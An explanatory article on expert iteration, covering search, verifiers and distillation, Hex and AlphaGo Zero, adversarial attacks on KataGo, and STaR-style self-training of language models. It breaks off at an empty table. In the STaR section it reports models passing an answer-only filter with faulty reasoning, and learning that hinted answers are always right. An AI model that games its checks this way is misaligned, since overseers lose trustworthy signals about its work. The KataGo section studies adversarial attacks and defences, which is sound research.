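# Expert Iteration: Training a Language Model on What It Finds by Search

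## How a model can be trained on better answers than it usually gives

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model on what it finds by search. The model uses extra computation to search for better answers than it usually gives, and a check picks out the good ones. Training on those makes the model more likely to give such answers without searching. The improved model then does the next round of searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and used it to train a program to play the board game Hex. Researchers have since applied it to language models, using it to produce training data for mathematics, formal proof and computer code.

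The model trains on data it generated itself, so we need to explain where the improvement comes from. The explanation uses a few definitions and a little probability.

### Policy, search, verifier, distillation

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To sample an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answer's tokens gives p(y|x), the probability that the model writes answer y when given problem x. Two answers sampled for the same problem usually differ, and sometimes only one of them is right.

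Expert iteration comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. In Hex, an action is a move. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a language model as a policy for school arithmetic. The model takes the problem and the steps written so far and proposes the next step, so each step is an action. An action can also be a single token or the whole answer, and the mathematics is simplest when it is the whole answer.

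Inference-time search uses extra computation on one problem to generate and compare many complete or partial attempts. The simplest version, best-of-n, samples n complete answers and keeps the one that a checker or scorer rates highest. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Hex program, instead grows a tree of possible continuations and explores further along branches that have done well so far. A search can also consist of repairs, as in *Compile to Compress* (2026), where a theorem prover keeps revising its last failed proof until one passes or the budget runs out.

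Repeated sampling alone can find right answers that a model usually misses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model 250 tries at each of a set of real software issues from GitHub, and the share it solved rose from 15.9% with one try to 56%. Unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) identified the successes. On a set of mathematics problems with no such test, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems in 100 samples and for 98.44% in 10,000. But majority voting and a learned scorer often failed to select a right answer when the samples contained one. The largest gain from either method over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems solved.

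The verifier, which determines whether an output is good, is therefore important. It can be the rules of a game, a proof checker, unit tests, a known answer, or another network trained to score outputs. Verifiers make mistakes, and a false positive (a wrong or badly reasoned output that the verifier accepts) goes into the training data with the other accepted outputs.

The last piece is distillation, which means training a network to reproduce directly what another model, or a search, produced with more computation. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses a search that samples 8 solutions and has the model itself judge each one repeatedly, which takes up to 168 model calls per problem. With a 4-billion-parameter model, that search raised the score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 59.3% to 68.0%. Lee and Liang then ran the same kind of search on a separate set of training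 questions and trained the model on the solutions that passed. The trained model scored 69.3% on the competition with a single call per problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the search scored higher than the trained model on that competition, 67.7% to 64.7%.

### The loop

Put together, these pieces make a loop of four steps.

1. Search: the current model attempts a set of problems with extra computation.
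2. Check: the verifier accepts some of the outputs and rejects the rest.
3. Train: the developers train the model on the accepted outputs.
4. Repeat: the newly trained model does the searching in the next round.

In a board game, the search's preference among moves takes the place of the accepted answer. Anthony and colleagues call the network that learns the "apprentice", and the apprentice combined with search the "expert". The expert is slower but plays better. In one round, the apprentice can improve by at most the difference in strength between them, and how much it improves depends on how well it imitates the expert. Repeating the loop makes sense because the expert includes the apprentice, so a better apprentice improves the search and gives the next round a better expert to imitate.

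*AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to turn informal descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Over three rounds, the model made 12,225 attempts, with several chances to repair each one. Of these attempts, 4,960 (about 41%) passed the checks. The run produced 6,652 training examples, and more of them were repairs than first attempts.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closely related to expert iteration. It raises the probability of outputs that an automatic checker accepts and lowers the probability of those it rejects. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) explains that standard reinforcement learning updates the model continually and samples from the latest version, while expert iteration samples a whole batch from the previous round's fixed model before training. The two methods are similar enough that experiments on one are often relevant to the other.

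### Why the accepted answers are better than typical ones

Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes. Let v(x,y) be 1 if it accepts answer y to problem x, and 0 otherwise. Sampling from the model and throwing away the rejects is the same as sampling from a new distribution:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · v(x,y) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the model's acceptance rate on the problem, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again. Say a model gives one correct solution 4% of the time, a different correct solution 1%, and wrong answers the other 95%. After filtering, the two correct solutions have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as before, and the wrong answers have none. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that of all distributions that give wrong answers zero probability, this one is the closest to the original model by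 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Ordinary supervised training on the accepted samples pushes the model towards this distribution.

The filter only selects from answers the model could already produce, so the new information comes from the verifier's decision to accept or reject each one. The developers hope that training the network to favour the accepted answers will also improve how it approaches problems outside the training set.

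Without a verifier, the target in the formula is p(y|x) itself, so a model trained on its own samples has nothing to learn on average. Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered solutions made their 4-billion-parameter model worse at coding, while training on filtered solutions from the same model improved it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. Their model writes complete small video games, and the verifier launches each one and accepts it if it starts without errors. One round of training on accepted games raised the rate of clean launches from 8.8% to 13.6% on kinds of game absent from the training set. When they trained on the same number of examples chosen by a check so lenient that it passed 887 of 888 candidates, the rate was 8.6%, no better than before training.

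Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They trained a model on its own solutions without checking them for correctness, and its score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. When sampling the solutions, they changed the temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities) and cut off the unlikely tokens. They attribute the gain to this reshaping of the distribution, which suppresses stray tokens where the code allows only one sensible continuation and keeps the variety where it allows several. The reshaping works as a kind of filter on tokens instead of answers. Changing the settings of the original model without training it never gave a score above 43.5%. However, Lee and Liang also cut off unlikely tokens and saw performance fall. The particular settings probably matter a good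 deal, but the models and training problems differed too.

Expert iteration also differs from copying a stronger model, where the teacher's ability limits the student's, as Zhang and colleagues note. In expert iteration, the teacher is the student plus a search, so the limit can rise each round. In practice the two methods overlap, since many runs begin with some copying. For example, Zhou and colleagues first trained their model on 111 reference games.

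### Which problems supply the data

The filter can only keep what the search finds. Write p for the chance that a single try at a given problem succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over a set of problems, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the single-try score. With 64 tries per problem, the results are as follows.

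| Chance that one try succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Average number of successes in 64 | Factor by which filtering raises the odds of a correct answer being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | almost 100% | 61 | 1.05 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 32 | 2 |
| 5% | 96% | 3.2 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.006 | 10,000 |

The last column is 1/p, the ratio of the new probability of a correct answer to the old one. On the 95% problem, the search succeeds nearly every time, and the model learns almost nothing from it. On the 0.01% problem, an accepted answer would teach the model a lot, but 64 tries almost never produce one. The useful data come from problems between these extremes. Without some limit, easy problems also dominate the training set, with each contributing 61 answers for every 3 from a hard one. In one version of their loop, Uesato and colleagues prevented this by keeping only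 one correct solution per problem.

The same rule applies more strictly in reinforcement learning. Common methods compare a group of tries at the same problem, so a group that entirely succeeds or entirely fails gives no signal. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) puts the chance of such a group at p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the model's solve rate on the problem and G is the number of tries. With 8 tries, that chance is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a learning signal proportional to p(1−p), which peaks at a 50% solve rate.

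*Question Begets Question* (2026) generated a stream of new competition problems from ones the model had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, and the model kept improving until the end of training. When the starting problems were ones it had solved 1 to 7 times, its performance peaked midway through training and then declined. This is only one reinforcement-learning experiment, but it suggests that problems of "middling" difficulty can lean towards the easy side, and that aiming for a solve rate of exactly 50% would be a mistake.

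Training also expands the set of tasks that search can solve. In the video-game experiment, the model made 8 tries at each of 111 training tasks per round. The first search yielded at least one accepted game for 48 tasks, the second for 77 and the third for 101. By the end of the third round, the single-try success rate on unfamiliar kinds of game had reached 42.2%. Training on solved tasks had evidently made some unsolved ones easier. Even a small increase in the single-try success rate can make a solution much more likely to be found. If the rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries rises from 0.6% to 47%.

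Success on individual problems rises less steadily. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 school-mathematics problems through a reinforcement-learning run. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, but the rate on more than half of the problems changed direction at least once by 12.5 percentage points or more. Only 5% did so by 25 points, and some of the smaller swings may be sampling noise. Labels such as "unsolvable" also call for caution, because they depend on the number of samples drawn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined problems that earlier work had called unlearnable and found that they did improve in training, about a third as fast as the others.

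### Three meanings of "beyond the base model"

The base model is the model before the loop began. When people write that training has taken a model beyond what its base model could produce directly, they may mean any of three things, so the results in the following cases need to be sorted by which meaning applies.

The weakest claim is that the trained model does better than one typical try by the base model. Pass@1 measures this improvement, which one should expect from the filter alone. The improvement can be very large and very useful even if it involves only problems that the base model would have solved within a few dozen tries.

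A stronger claim is that the trained model solves problems the base model would not solve in any practical number of tries. Researchers test this with pass@k at a large k, and they dispute how often trained models pass. The result also depends on how many tries count as practical. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, counts a problem as out of reach if 256 tries have at most a 40% chance of solving it, which means a success rate of at most about 0.2% per try. Many of those problems would be easy to solve with 10,000 tries.

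Search could plausibly pass this test by checking solutions one step at a time. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. A complete sampled solution would then be correct once in ten billion tries. If a verifier could reliably check each step, the search would need about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all, and the model could train on a solution it would almost never find by sampling complete answers. However, reliable checks on single steps are hard to obtain.

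The strongest claim, that the trained model produces text the base model never would, is almost never literally true. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note that the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing unless the sampling settings forbid it. With unlimited samples, the base model would solve everything. But a particular 200-token proof in which each token has a one-in-ten chance comes up about once in 10^200 samples. Even if a great many other proofs would also work, no computer could draw enough samples to find one. A model that learned to write such a proof would have made a real gain, which belongs under the second meaning.

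## Hex and Go: the first demonstrations

Hex is a two-player game on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their own two opposite edges with an unbroken chain wins. The game cannot end in a draw, and a computer can play a full game very quickly, but playing well requires planning many moves ahead. Anthony and colleagues therefore tested expert iteration on Hex, using a 9×9 board. They gave their program the rules but no human games or advice on strategy.

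### The algorithm line by line

Their pseudocode has eight lines, the last of which only closes the loop. In words, the other seven are:

1. Start with some initial apprentice.
2. Build the first expert by giving that apprentice a tree search.
3. Repeat the remaining lines for a set number of rounds.
4. Have the current apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from the games.
5. Run the expert on every collected position and store its recommendation beside the position.
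6. Train a new apprentice to predict the recommendation from the position.
7. Build a new expert from the new apprentice and the search.

In line 4, the positions come from the apprentice's games even though the expert plays better. One reason is that the apprentice plays faster, because it picks moves without searching. Its games also contain the positions that its own mistakes lead to, and a network trained only on the expert's games would not learn what to do in those. Anthony and colleagues took just one position from each game because positions from the same game are too similar to add much information.

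Line 6 trains on only the latest round's data, which is wasteful because the searches take far more time than the training. An "online" version keeps the old recommendations and adds a smaller batch each round. It learned substantially faster than the basic version, even though some of its data came from weaker experts.

### How the tree search works

To choose one move, the Hex program runs 10,000 simulations from the current position. It stores the results in a tree, where each node is a position and each branch is a move. Each simulation has four steps.

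The first is selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, and at each position s it takes the move a with the highest score:

UCT(s,a) = r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(s,a) is the number of those that then took move a, and r(s,a) is the total of their results. The first term is therefore the move's average result so far. The second term is larger for moves with few visits, and the constant c sets its weight. With c at 0.25 and 10,000 visits to the position, the second term is about 0.01 for a move with 5,000 visits and about 0.08 for a move with 100. The search tries the less-visited move next unless its average is more than about 0.07 lower.

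Next, in the expansion step, the program adds the first position the walk reaches that is not yet in the tree. For evaluation, the plain version of the search plays random moves from there to the end of the game and notes who won. In the backup step, the program adds the result to the totals of every move on the path and raises their visit counts by one. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than averages, since a move with three visits can have a high average by luck.

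Plain search begins each move with no idea which branches deserve attention. The apprentice supplies one, through a bonus that Anthony and colleagues add to the selection score:

w · π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

In this term π(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for the move, after temperature tuning, and w is 100. A move with a probability of 30% starts with a bonus of 30, which outweighs everything else in the formula because an average result cannot exceed 1. The bonus falls to 0.3 after 99 visits and to 0.03 after 999. The apprentice therefore guides the search at first, but the simulated results determine where it ends up. With the bonus, the best setting for c dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, so the apprentice was now guiding much of the exploration.

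### What the apprentice learns to copy

The expert's recommendation can take two forms. The obvious one is the move it chose, a*. Training then minimises

−log π(a*|s)

which is small when the apprentice gives that move a high probability. The alternative is to copy the whole distribution of visits, by minimising

−Σ [ n(s,a) / n(s) ] · log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all the legal moves. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each target, using the same 100,000 positions. The two were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, with errors on 47.0% and 47.7% of positions. But the network that had learned from visits was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results: a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of games, and a lead of 200 about three in four.

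The networks made about the same number of errors, so the difference must lie in which errors they made. Suppose the search gives 5,200 visits to one move and 4,800 to another because they are about equally good. Under the first target, the second move counts as completely wrong, the same as a move that loses the game. Under the visit target, the choice is nearly a toss-up, so the network is penalized only slightly for preferring the second move and fits more closely the positions where one move is much better. Anthony and colleagues had both networks play their most probable move in the test games, so a difference in how sharply they concentrated their probabilities cannot explain the result. Visit counts also help inside the loop, because the next search needs sensible probabilities for all the moves, including those the last expert rejected.

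### Results in Hex

With three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network gained another 120 Elo. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, although that search ran 10,000 simulations per move and the network ran none. Adding the network to the search produced an expert that beat the plain search in 97% of games. Running the network made the search about half as fast, so a fair comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of games against the original plain search.

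These results measure the two factors that determine how fast the loop learns: the gap between apprentice and expert, and how much of that gap the next apprentice closes. In the first round, the apprentice closed the whole gap, since it matched the plain search. The new expert then opened a gap of roughly 600 Elo, based on its 97% score, compared with about 40 Elo from doubling the simulations.

Neither factor is guaranteed. An earlier project trained a network on 800,000 moves that a tree search had chosen in Atari games, but the network played much worse than the search. Improving one factor can also weaken the other. A longer search makes a stronger expert but labels fewer positions in a given time, and a larger network imitates better but slows the search down.

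For comparison, Anthony and colleagues trained the same starting network with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that plays games without search and makes the winning side's moves more probable. Across five runs of each method, expert iteration reached a higher level of play with the same number of network evaluations and improved more steadily. Anthony and colleagues think search helps because it considers several replies to each move, which stops the network from learning plans that work only against its current opponent.

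Adding a value model to the search in a longer run made both the expert and the apprentice considerably stronger. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in the run. The final expert won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, with 10,000 iterations each. MoHex is somewhat faster per iteration, so matching iterations slightly favors the new program. The expert won 59.3% of games against MoHex with 100,000 iterations. MoHex 2.0, which was not available for testing, is about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board. A 75.3% score is a lead of only about 190 Elo, so the newer version would probably have been a close match.

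### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A team at DeepMind had independently developed the same method for Go, using about 100,000 times as much training computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described the result, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and was given only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

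AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a value v that predicts who will win. The random playouts are gone: when a simulation reaches a new position, the network's value is the evaluation. The selection rule also changes. At each position the search takes the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √( Σ N(s,b) ) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

Q is the average value of the positions found beyond the move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s,a) is its visit count, and the sum is the total number of visits to all the moves from s. The network's probability now multiplies the whole exploration term, so the search could ignore a move indefinitely if its probability were close to zero. To prevent this, at the root of the tree (the actual position on the board) the program uses a mix of 75% network probability and 25% random noise. The noise comes from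 a distribution that puts most of its weight on a small random set of moves, so different searches are pushed towards different moves. The Hex program didn't need this noise, because its formula ensures that the search tries every move at the root at least once.

After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second uses the visit target again, with π for the search's distribution and p for the network's. The third discourages large weights. Only the first term uses information from outside the system, since the rules of Go determine z. The visit counts in the second term come from the search itself, so they are only as good as the values that guided it.

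Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and measured how much of its strength came from search. With search, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for so large a gap. Its rating was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used both search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. The apprentice, without search, was therefore about as strong as that entire system, but by then the expert was about 2,000 points stronger.

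They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better, getting 54.3% right on one test set, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player overtook it within a day, so predicting human moves more accurately did not lead to stronger play.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per training move, half as many as before, and scaled the noise to the number of legal moves in each game. It won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 of 100 against the shogi program Elmo. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

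All of these players went far beyond their starting point in the second of the three senses set out earlier. An untrained network picks Go moves roughly at random, and no practical number of random games would include one played at a professional level. The search reached that level by improving individual moves, and the network carried each round's improvements into the next.

### When improvement is guaranteed

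Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating the current policy (working out how well it does from each position) and improving it (using those values to choose better moves). AlphaGo Zero improves its policy with tree search and evaluates it using the results of games played with search.

The exact method comes with a guarantee. Take one player facing an opponent who never changes. Let V(s) be the expected result when the old policy plays on from position s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected result when the player makes move a and then returns to the old policy. Suppose that a new policy π′ satisfies

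Σ π′(a|s) · Q(s,a) ≥ V(s)

in every position. Then π′ does at least as well as the old policy from every position. To see why, imagine a player who uses π′ for one move and the old policy afterwards. By the condition, this player does no worse than before. Now let the player use π′ for two moves. The condition also holds in whatever position the second move starts from, so again the result is no worse. Adding one move at a time eventually gives a player who uses π′ for the whole game.

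In self-play the opponent also changes, so the argument no longer applies directly. Exact policy iteration would still reach perfect play in Hex, because each round extends correct play backwards from the end of the game by at least one move. After the first round, both sides play correctly when one cell is empty. This makes the values of positions with two empty cells correct, so after the second round both sides play those correctly too. A 9×9 board has 81 cells, so 81 rounds would be enough.

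No computer can carry this out, because the same board has more than 10^38 arrangements of stones, even if many could never arise in play. Practical versions use estimated values, visit a tiny fraction of the positions, and replace the improved policy with a network that only imitates it. Any of these approximations can break the condition. Even a low rate of imitation errors matters, because an apprentice that copies the expert's move 99% of the time will still depart from it at least once in about a third of 40-move games, and one bad move can lose the game.

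As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero therefore tested each new network in 400 games against the current best, and used it to generate data only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped the test and used the latest network, and Anthony and colleagues had not needed such a test in Hex. Training went smoothly in all three cases, so there is good experimental evidence for steady improvement even though the theorem does not cover it. But the 55% test shows only that a player beats its predecessor in the kinds of positions their games reach.

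### Exchanging training for search

If training moves the results of search into the network, a better-trained player should need less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much less. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style Hex players of different sizes, saved copies at many stages of training, and had the copies play each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the test-time search from 1 node to 512.

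Training a player with ten times as much computation let it keep the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a player that needed 150 nodes per move could manage with about 10. Search can't be reduced below one node per move. Training happens once, while search happens at every move, so the extra training saves computation overall if the player will play enough games. The same arithmetic appears in arguments about using one language model to train its successor.

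Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. Jones considers this the key distinction between the two, but it does not explain why training compute and search compute trade off at nearly one for one.

More computation also improved play at a steady rate. Between random and perfect play, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of games. The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that the odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones notes that this may be a coincidence.

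*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found steady gains of this kind for AlphaZero-style players of Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) treats the results as part of the same pattern. If the law carried over to Go and chess, AlphaZero should have used a network up to a hundred times larger for the same training time. But the 2022 paper warns that those games are much bigger and may behave differently, and a smaller network takes less compute to run during search. The fifteen-for-ten rate comes from one simple game on a small board and may well differ in other games.

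### What a game provides that text does not

Much of this success depended on properties of board games that most text lacks. The programs have the exact rules, so they can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game, so the value model never learns from a loss wrongly recorded as a win. No program can check an essay that way, and even a correct answer to a mathematics problem can follow from bad reasoning.

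Hex and Go also have few legal moves per turn. Hex has at most 81, so 10,000 simulations could try every first move more than a hundred times, and Go has at most 362, counting the pass. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so 10,000 simulations could not try each one even once. Searches over text therefore have to consider fewer candidates or take larger steps. AlphaProof, DeepMind's later system for formal proof, needed changes to its search for this kind of reason.

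Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games at every skill level, and the p(1−p) learning signal described earlier peaks at a 50% success rate. A fixed set of mathematics problems, by contrast, gets easier as the model improves, so developers have to find or generate harder ones. But a copy has the same weaknesses as the player and may never exploit them.

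### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. They used the same kind of loop, in which a network guides a tree search and learns from it, but each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

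Wang and colleagues' first attacker used 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, using 14% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Amateur players could beat this attacker, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human.

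In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Silver and colleagues had argued in the AlphaZero paper that a network's errors tend to cancel in tree search because the search averages over many positions. But averaging will not help much if the network errs in the same direction on nearly every position that contains such a ring.

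One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later network running only 32 simulations per move, so the network could learn to handle these positions once they appeared in its data. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

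In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough defences. They tested later KataGo networks that had trained on more of the seeded positions. They put another copy through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn. They also trained a new player from its own games, replacing KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

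| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
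| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped somewhat, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows, and the final defender reliably beat attackers from earlier rounds. Most of the new attacks were still versions of the ring attack. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also classed the separately trained attack and the one on the transformer as ring attacks. A human who understands one version can defend against the others about as easily, but the networks seem to have learned the examples without the general rule, so missing data is only part of the problem. The gift attack exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

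*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which substantially reduced the original attacker's success rate from an average of 70%. But a defence that works against an existing attacker may fail against one trained to beat it, as KataGo's did.

The result for the vision transformer rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a player that meets only an equal that judges positions the same way has little reason to explore lines they both misjudge. They have not proved this, and they say the weakness may belong to deep learning in general. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or against many more attacks. Training against more attacks would take a lot of computation with present methods, since finding the attacks in the nine-round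 experiment took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

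## STaR and ReST-EM: sampling solutions and keeping those with correct answers

The early loops for language models used a much simpler search than Go programs, which compare hundreds of continuations before each move. The loops sampled whole solutions, compared each final answer with the known one, and trained on the solutions that matched. This method requires problems with known answers, which are much easier to collect than worked solutions, but no search tree or value model. The main papers date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. The papers are now of historical interest, although larger training pipelines still filter solutions this way.

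### STaR

In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, but they had almost no written reasoning to train it on. Their base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Each round went as follows.

1. The program puts about ten worked examples in front of each training question. The model imitates them, writing some reasoning (a "rationale") and then an answer.
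2. The program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program shows it the correct answer as a hint and asks for a rationale again. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, the program stores it with the hint removed.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J (train it further) on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. The new model starts the next round, and the loop continues until the score stops rising.

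Step 3 is called rationalization. Without it, a question that the model always gets wrong adds no training data, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. The hint helps because working backwards from a known answer is often easier than solving the question from scratch. STaR makes only one attempt per question, taking the most probable token each time, so it relies on the hint for questions that other versions might solve by drawing more samples.

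In an invented example modeled on the paper's addition task, the model must add 57 and 68, working from the right and writing down each carry. In round one, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and omits the carry. It then adds 5 and 6 and answers 115, which the filter rejects. The program prompts it again with the answer, 125, as a hint. This time the model carries the 1, gets 12 from 5 + 6 + 1, and ends at 125. The program stores the question and the working without the hint, then trains a fresh copy of GPT-J on all the stored examples. In round two, the new model gets 57 + 68 without the hint. If it has learned to carry, its answer passes the filter and its working enters the next training set. If not, it gets the hint again. In the actual experiment, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

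After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps. Without rationalization, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it had mastered the next shorter length, while with rationalization it learned several lengths at once. Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, and the model then solved many sums of nine or ten digits, lengths it had not been trained on.

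The other two tests were in ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with five options each. GSM8K has school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
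| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the last score nearly equals the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger. The score is slightly inflated because Zelikman and colleagues reported the best result they saw. On GSM8K, rationalization supplied usable solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions, and the run with rationalization had ten more rounds, so the hints may not explain any of the extra 0.6 points.

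The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so a model that guesses among five options passes it a fifth of the time. On CommonsenseQA, the model was asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. It wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" in its rationale and then chose the tree, which is correct. Hints can make this worse. In some runs, the training data included examples with hints, and the model learned that the hinted answer is always right. When asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport but concluded "train station", the official answer.

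Training did seem to improve the reasoning overall. Zelikman and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rank the model's rationales from before and after training, using questions it answered correctly both times. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher, though this was a small preliminary test.

Uesato and colleagues measured how often the reasoning behind a correct answer was faulty. They ran the loop, which they called expert iteration, on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model and compared three ways of choosing what to train on. For each trained model, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for major mistakes.

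With the final-answer filter, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and the program kept those with correct final answers, as in STaR. Another version kept the solution that scored highest with an outcome reward model, a network trained to predict from the steps so far whether the final answer will be right. In the last version, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and a process reward model, trained on human judgements of 9,856 steps, picked the best one to continue from.

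| Starting point | What the loop selected by | How the program chose among 96 test answers | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
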